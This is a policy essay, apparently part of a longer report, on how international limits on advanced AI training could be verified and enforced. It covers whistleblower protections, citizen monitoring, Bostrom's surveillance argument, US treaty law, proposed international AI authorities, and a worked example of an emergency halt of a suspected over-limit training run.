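Governments have not adopted the plan. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause" that would have protected citizens who report violations, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton.

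### Listening for bombs in Kazakhstan

Scientists outside the US government have monitored a Soviet nuclear test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country. The scientists wanted to show that verification was no longer an obstacle to a test ban. An American team left in July for Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, and by late summer seismometers were running at three places around the Soviet site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. NRDC expected permanent instruments in deep boreholes to detect explosions as small as a few tons.

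The American government was less welcoming and would admit the Soviet scientists to the proposed sites in Nevada only if they agreed to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of Washington's preferred measuring method. They did not accept, so NRDC planned to choose the sites without a Soviet visit. Some moderates in Congress, however, took the project as a sign that Moscow had changed its mind about verification. In August the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, but negotiators dropped the measure in talks with the Senate.

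The project was less independent in Moscow than in Washington, because the Communist Party's leadership approved the Soviet side of it and told the propaganda department to publicise it. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in 1985, so at first there were no Soviet explosions to detect. The scientists showed that monitoring could work, but not that it would catch a government that was cheating. American and Chinese researchers could do the same for AI by testing inspection methods together on a small data centre, if both governments gave them visas.

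Companies now sell satellite images to the public, so outsiders can watch many sites without entering the country. But the Princeton workshop report warns of a "selective gaze". Most of the groups that study such images are in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to look at countries that Western governments already suspect. They could end up watching Chinese AI data centres closely and American ones much less. Volunteers could instead choose sites by drawing lots, as inspectors would.

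### Protection for AI employees

Most useful reports about AI would come from employees. For a long time the law gave them little help, because many whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, and a dangerous AI experiment may be legal. Employees also had financial reasons to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company.

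Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers at AI developers. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it, every month, what they have done about the report. These protections cover only staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed payments for a secret data centre would have to rely on other laws.

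The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors as well as employees, and an employer who dismisses someone after a report generally must prove it had another reason. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect whistleblowers at AI companies nationwide.

These laws protect people who report to their own employer or authorities, and none was written for a treaty. An American who gave classified information to a foreign inspector could go to prison, and Chinese law allows a life sentence for passing state secrets abroad. If a mutual limit depended on reports from employees, both countries would need to name an international office to which employees could legally report, as Clark and Sohn proposed.

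### Hoaxes, informers and reprisals

False reports could outnumber true ones. If 50,000 people work on advanced AI and one in a thousand makes a mistaken or malicious report each year, there will be 50 false reports a year. If 20 people know of a real violation and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But investigators should expect only about two true reports among 52, so they should quietly check records before anyone makes a public accusation. A government that wanted to cheat could also send hundreds of hoaxes to discredit the system.

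Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports and punished deliberate lies. That would reduce hoaxes, but it would also deter the people with the most to fear from reporting. An office could instead learn the informant's name, confirm where she works and keep her identity from everyone else, including the investigators.

Encouraging people to report one another has an ugly history. East Germany's secret police had about 189,000 informers in 1989, roughly one for every 90 residents. Rotblat recognised that reporting would look like disloyalty, and hoped people would come to put loyalty to humanity above loyalty to their nation. His register of scientists still sounds uncomfortably like a police file, and it could cast suspicion on someone who stopped publishing because of illness. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes that are narrow in scope and not public. A programme for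 AI could accept reports about large training runs and hidden data centres, and destroy anything about a colleague's opinions or private life. A right to report is also safer than the duty Rotblat proposed, because a government could use a duty to prosecute people for failing to report.

Reprisals are most likely in closed societies, but they also happen in open ones. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons. Israeli agents seized him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Rotblat thought that even in a country like Saddam Hussein's Iraq, it would be hard to keep people silent if the treaty put monitoring offices there, since a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. Later events in Iraq gave some reason to doubt this. In 2002 the Security Council authorised inspectors to take Iraqi scientists and their families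 abroad for interviews, but the inspectors had not interviewed anyone abroad when war began the following March.

So a lack of reports is stronger evidence of compliance in some countries than in others. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a country is cheating. If a violation would produce a report 88% of the time, as in the example above, a year without reports lowers their estimate to about 3%. In a country where fear reduces the chance of a report to 10%, a year without reports lowers it only to about 18%.

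## Who makes, enforces and judges the limits?

If a report of a secret training run turns out to be true, somebody has to stop the run. An authority that can do this anywhere in the world needs considerable power, and a government, a company or the authority's own staff might want to use that power for something else. An authority too weak to stop the run would leave the danger in place.

### The case for more policing

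The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His argument has four steps:

1. If technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.
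2. Under present conditions, governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, and nothing reliably makes governments cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
3. Secrecy, restrictions on materials, deterrence and greater caution would each prevent some disasters but not others.
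4. General protection therefore requires police who can stop almost any attempt in advance, and global governance strong enough to hold states to agreements they would gain by breaking.

Bostrom illustrates this by imagining that in 1933 Leo Szilard had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal, and the threat of prison would not have deterred someone ready to die. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which is more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion.

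The police would have to catch nearly all of them beforehand. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output.

Monitoring citizens does not help when governments themselves have a reason to use a destructive technology, for instance because whoever strikes first wins. Bostrom, who mentions AI as one possible source of such a technology, thinks some authority above the states would then have to forbid its destructive use and send inspectors. A government that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

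He also doubts that the world can wait for a clear warning. A surveillance system takes years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. During the Cold War both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

### The risk of lasting tyranny

Bostrom accepts that a dictator could use the same system to find rebels, and that an intolerant majority could use it to suppress people who live differently. He adds that if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, its rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Even an unused system, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", is dangerous. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that police switched on only with a warrant, and who feared what would happen if people acting from panic or malice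 gained control of them.

He suggests building the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. The Patriot Act gives that idea some support. Congress passed it only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it greatly expanded surveillance.

Bostrom's claims are narrower than his critics sometimes suppose. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world governance, and does not judge whether they outweigh the benefits. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. He would begin with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories.

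The case for an authority to enforce limits depends heavily on risk estimates that nobody has. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of devastation is 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. An authority that removed that risk entirely but had a 0.2% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny would have about an 18% chance of becoming one within a century. Someone might still want the authority because they think extinction is far worse than tyranny, or because they trust its safeguards and would put the 0.2% much lower.

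The most advanced AI is still harder to build than Szilard's imaginary bomb, so inspectors can watch data centres instead of people. If a few dozen chips became enough to build it, inspectors would have to look inside ordinary offices and homes. Governments that want to avoid Bostrom's panopticon therefore have a reason to agree on a limit while the equipment is still easy to find.

Bostrom also notes that, for the purposes of his argument, one dominant superpower could impose the rules on everyone else. That might prevent a catastrophe, but the limit would not be mutual, because the superpower would have accepted no restriction itself.

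### How the United States adopted a treaty

National constitutions already divide the work of keeping an international limit. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26 (Bowman 2003, *Chemical Weapons Convention*), seven more than it needed. Congress took another 18 months to pass a law carrying it out.

The U.S. Senate (1997) arranged for legislators to oversee both the president and the inspectors by attaching conditions "binding upon the President". Any amendment to the treaty had to come back to the Senate. After the first year, the president had to withhold half of the American contribution to the treaty organisation's budget until it had an independent audit office. Senators also expected officials to brief Congress at least four times a year on whether other countries were complying.

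Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention feared that foreign inspectors would search American businesses without good reason. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* predicted that voters would grow angry when an inspector demanded a company's files. Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms obtained a compromise under which the government would need a judge's warrant if a site's owner refused entry (Voteview, *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*).

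Under the law that Congress passed in 1998, now part of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, an owner may refuse inspectors "for any reason or no reason". For a routine visit, the government then asks for an administrative warrant. The judge must promptly grant it if the government shows, among other things, that the plant has to report its chemicals and that inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. For a challenge inspection, which another country demands because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

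This difference matters for AI because random selection can justify a routine warrant but not a criminal one. A judge could approve a random visit to a registered data centre because the law would make registered sites subject to inspection, but a random draw would give her no reason to think that an unregistered warehouse contained anything illegal. A treaty that relies on random inspections should therefore require every large data centre to register.

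American law also keeps inspectors away from financial, personnel and research data unless the treaty requires them to see it, and forbids them to send samples to laboratories abroad. The president may refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security. The treaty doesn't let a host country refuse a challenge inspection on those grounds, so a president who used the exception could put the United States in breach. If every government copied the exception, challenge inspections would be least useful in countries that had a lot to hide.

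### A burn on the thumb

A quarrel between former friends tested the law again. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had fathered her closest friend's unborn child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered only a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

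The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Congress had copied the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, which covers almost any toxic chemical used for a non-peaceful purpose. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the states normally punish local assaults, and that the Court would not read a federal law as covering them unless Congress had clearly said so. He added that nobody would ordinarily call Bond's revenge "combat". The Court overturned her conviction without deciding how far the treaty itself reached.

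Many lawyers had expected the justices to go further in *Bond* and limit Congress's power to carry out treaties. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, points out that only three justices wanted to limit which subjects a treaty may cover. He sees the decision as part of a pattern in which the Court distrusts presidents who act without a clear law but lets Congress have the final word. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), for example, the Court held that the president could not, on his own authority, make American courts obey a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Congress could have done so by passing a law.

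A limit on AI could run into the problems seen in both cases. If Congress banned "dangerous AI development" without defining it, prosecutors might charge a student who taught a small model to write insulting emails, and a court might then narrow the law in a way that also protected a large company. A numerical ceiling on training compute would leave prosecutors and courts less room for interpretation. An international tribunal could also order a developer in Texas to stop, but the order would not bind American courts until Congress gave it legal force.

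US presidents often make international agreements without the Senate. Between 1939 and 2013 the United States made about 17,300 agreements on the president's authority and only about 1,100 treaties, according to Human Rights First's *The Supreme Court Issues Its Decision in Bond*. Such agreements are quick to make but easy to leave. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 under Obama, left in 2020 under Trump, rejoined in 2021 under Biden and left again in January 2026 under Trump. Senate approval is not complete protection, since President George W. Bush withdrew from a missile defence treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. But a president cannot repeal a law, so if the limits were also written into law, companies would have to keep obeying them even after the government left the agreement.

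### An accord without a statute

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took much less time than the chemical treaty. Six companies signed it at the end of a lunch on 29 September 2026. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a defence official and the head of the government's personnel office.

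Clayton's group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its announced duties are to coordinate federal policy and deal with companies, consumers and religious organisations. Nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group will look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could improve its response under existing law.

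| | Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | The president and six companies |
| Who made it law | Congress | Nobody |
| Who can order a search | A judge | Nobody, under the Accord |
| Who hears a dispute | The courts | No court, under the Accord |
| Time from signature to a law in force | Almost six years | No law planned |

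Trump created the group to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton told The Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high". An official with that view would find it awkward to tell an American company to stop. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974.

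An accord is still useful because it can start within weeks, and officials can learn from it which promises companies can keep before Congress writes them into law. If Clayton's report recommends such a law, the Accord might serve as a first draft. Until Congress passes one, though, the Accord gives a foreign government little reason to restrain its own companies.

### A ban proposed in Westminster

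British legislators have proposed limits that the American government has ruled out. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both houses of Parliament, called for a law covering AI across the economy. A legal summary on Mondaq says the committee would ban the development of very powerful systems that might evade human control, including superintelligence. Public consultation would settle the details.

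The committee also wants an independent regulator that could test AI systems, approve high-risk ones in advance, and order companies to withdraw dangerous ones. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models but cannot demand access to them. The committee's plan would require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to the institute.

The proposed regulator would write mandatory codes of practice, investigate companies, punish those that broke the codes, judge complaints and order remedies for individuals. British regulators often make, enforce and judge rules in this way, and courts or specialist tribunals hear appeals against their decisions. That may be acceptable for regulating biased recruitment tools. But under a ban on superintelligence, a company could lose billions of pounds and a mistake could be irreversible, so Parliament would do better to write the main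 limit itself and leave only the technical details to the regulator.

A parliamentary committee can recommend a law but not pass one. Another Mondaq article mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several attempts by individual members of Parliament to restrict AI. Such bills seldom become law without government support. A British ban would not by itself be a mutual limit, but Parliament could make it mutual by having it take effect when other countries passed the same ban.

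### Designs for an international authority

Several groups have proposed international bodies to do for AI what national institutions do within countries. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and then build lasting institutions, including a separate tribunal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. Under AIRA, a plan for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority, people chosen by lot would write the rules.

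| | Writes the rules | Inspects | Judges | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | States, by treaty and by agreement with the IAEA | The IAEA | The IAEA's board, then the Security Council | The Security Council |
| *A Narrow Path* | Treaty members and an international commission | The commission | An international AI tribunal | Member states |
| Scher and colleagues | Treaty members and an Executive Council | A technical body | Mainly the Council | Member states, in the last resort by force |
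| Trager and colleagues | An international organisation sets standards, and states enact them | States inspect companies; the organisation audits states | The organisation, by granting or refusing a certificate | Member states, by restricting trade |
| AIRA | An assembly chosen by lot | A governance committee | International arbitrators | Governments, if they adopt its recommendations |

Scher and colleagues' design could probably act fastest, because the main powers would meet in one Council. It would also concentrate power the most. If the United States and China dominated the Council, they could excuse each other and punish a smaller country for the same act. *A Narrow Path* deals with this better by having a tribunal do the judging, though a tribunal needs members willing to act against a powerful country that loses its case.

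Trager and colleagues' plan would leave each country in charge of its own companies. Aviation works in a similar way. From 2021 to 2023, American officials considered Mexico's supervision of its airlines inadequate and barred those airlines from adding routes to the United States until it improved. They could do this without policing the airlines inside Mexico. But the plan covers only civilian AI, and refusing to certify a country would do little to stop a military project.

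AIRA goes furthest in separating the tasks and involving the public, although voters could not remove its members, just as they cannot remove members of other citizens' assemblies. Its broad mandate is a more serious weakness because it includes promoting investment, rural broadband and smart cities. Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, AIRA would therefore encourage the industry it was supposed to restrain.

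Separate bodies protect against abuse only if different people control them. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of gaining control of each of three bodies, and misuse requires control of all three. If the chances are independent, the government has a 0.1% chance of controlling all three. If the same government appoints the leaders of all three, the chance may be close to 10%. The treaty could reduce this danger by barring any government from nominating the head of more than one body and by giving each body its own budget.

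The veto in the Security Council is a harder problem, since the countries most able to build dangerous AI include its permanent members. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around it. If a participant formally complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so none could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China called the move invalid. The permanent members agreed to this for Iran, but they probably wouldn't accept it for themselves.

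### One suspected breach

Suppose the United States, China and 30 other countries have agreed that nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations without permission. Their representatives set that ceiling after hearing from citizens' assemblies. An international inspectorate monitors registered data centres, and a separate tribunal hears disputes between governments. Congress has passed a law giving an American regulator and American courts their powers in this example.

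A company in Texas has declared that 20,000 H100 chips are answering users' questions. On the fifth day of the work, power meters show the steady pattern typical of training. At the rough speed used earlier, the chips can perform about 7 × 10²³ calculations a day. They would reach the ceiling between the fourteenth and fifteenth days, which leaves the officials a little over nine days to act.

| Day | Who acts | What they may do | Check on their power |
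|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The inspectorate | Ask the company to explain within 12 hours | It cannot order a halt |
| 6 | The American regulator | Halt the run for 72 hours | The halt ends by itself |
| 7 | A federal judge on duty | Confirm or lift the halt, and issue a warrant for inspectors | She must give written reasons |
| 9 | Three federal judges, after hearing both sides | Extend the halt once, for up to 14 days | The company can appeal |
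| By 19 | A federal appeals court | Uphold or lift the extension | It must decide within 10 days |

The company replies that it is adapting an old model for hospitals and is well below the ceiling, but it refuses to hand over its records. The regulator orders a halt. The company has used about 40% of the permitted calculations, and it saves the model so that it can resume where it stopped. If an hour on one chip costs $2, three days without the chips cost about $2.9 million. The treaty should provide compensation for a company that turns out to be innocent, because otherwise officials would hesitate to act and honest companies would resent inspections.

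With the warrant, inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the training. If the results match the records and the model is what the company said it was, the judges lift the halt. If the records are false, they extend it, and prosecutors can bring charges in a different court. The inspectors collect evidence but cannot fine anyone, and the judges cannot open a case themselves.

Despite the company's breach, the United States can still keep the agreement by stopping the run. The treaty is at risk if the regulator refuses to act, perhaps because the president says the run is vital to national security. The inspectorate could then go to an emergency panel of the tribunal, with no American or Chinese judges, and get a ruling within 48 hours. That would be the eighth day, about six days before the run reached the ceiling.

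The panel has no police in Texas, but it can declare the United States in breach and allow other members to suspend their own obligations or stop selling the country chip-making equipment. That might not stop the training run, but China would learn of the refusal before the model existed, and the president would know the consequences of refusing. A refusal on national security grounds should count as a breach unless the government lets inspectors check the run in some other way.

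A similar case in China would need more help from the tribunal because the Communist Party leads the courts. A developer could not count on an independent hearing, and Americans would not believe a Chinese judge who lifted a halt. The inspectorate should therefore be able to appeal to the tribunal against any national court's decision to let a run continue. The Senate would probably find it hard to accept this rule for American courts.

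### How many people should have to agree?

Requiring more people to approve a halt reduces mistaken halts but lets more real breaches continue. Suppose the regulator has three officers on duty, and each would independently approve a halt in 90% of real breaches and 10% of false alarms.

| Approvals needed | Real breaches halted | False alarms that lead to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Any one officer | 99.9% | 27.1% |
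| Any two officers | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three officers | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Approval from two of the three officers seems best for a 72-hour halt, because mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. For a measure that can't be undone, such as deleting a model or cutting a country off from chips, requiring all three officers and a judge would be better. Officers who share an office and read the same report will not decide independently, so one of them should work for a different agency.

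This procedure would be too slow for very fast breaches. If a company used a million chips instead of 20,000, it would reach the ceiling in about seven hours, before the first deadline passed. In such cases, meters would have to halt the run automatically, and people would review the halt afterwards. Companies could avoid most of these halts by giving notice of very large runs.

### Powers that expire

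An emergency halt should end unless a judge renews it, because officials are usually slow to give up a power. But expiry dates are weaker than they look. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. By the time it ended two years later, parliament had put several of its powers into ordinary law. With a limit of one extension, as in the example, the government must at least ask openly for a new law.

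An expiry date on inspections can be harmful. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, as it had done earlier with the team investigating chemical attacks in Syria. If the panel's mandate had been permanent, ending it would have required a Security Council vote, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed. The inspectorate for AI should therefore be permanent, but its power to interrupt people's work should be temporary.

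The ceiling falls between the two. If it expired on a known date, companies would stockpile chips and start the largest possible training run as soon as it lapsed. A fixed date for reviewing the ceiling avoids this, provided the old number stays in force until the members agree on a new one. But one group of countries could then block any change and keep a ceiling that later evidence had shown to be too strict. Allowing a large majority to change it, as in the Montreal Protocol, would make this less likely.

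A narrow mandate also protects people, since a body cannot easily abuse information it never collects. The treaty could follow the American chemical weapons law and list what inspectors may not examine, such as users' conversations, staff records and prices. Prosecutors should not be able to use what inspectors find for unrelated cases, or other agencies, such as tax offices, would want to join the inspections. But a mandate can become too narrow if the danger changes. If a new method made small training runs dangerous, inspectors who may look only for large ones would have to ignore them until the members widened the mandate.

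Courts can check all these powers only if they hear from more than one side. A special American court approves surveillance in national security cases, usually after hearing only the government. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected about a dozen of roughly 34,000 requests. The government may have prepared its requests carefully, but so few rejections are not a sign of tough questioning. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. A judge reviewing a halt based on secret evidence should have such a lawyer from the start, and a technical adviser who works for neither the regulator nor the developer.
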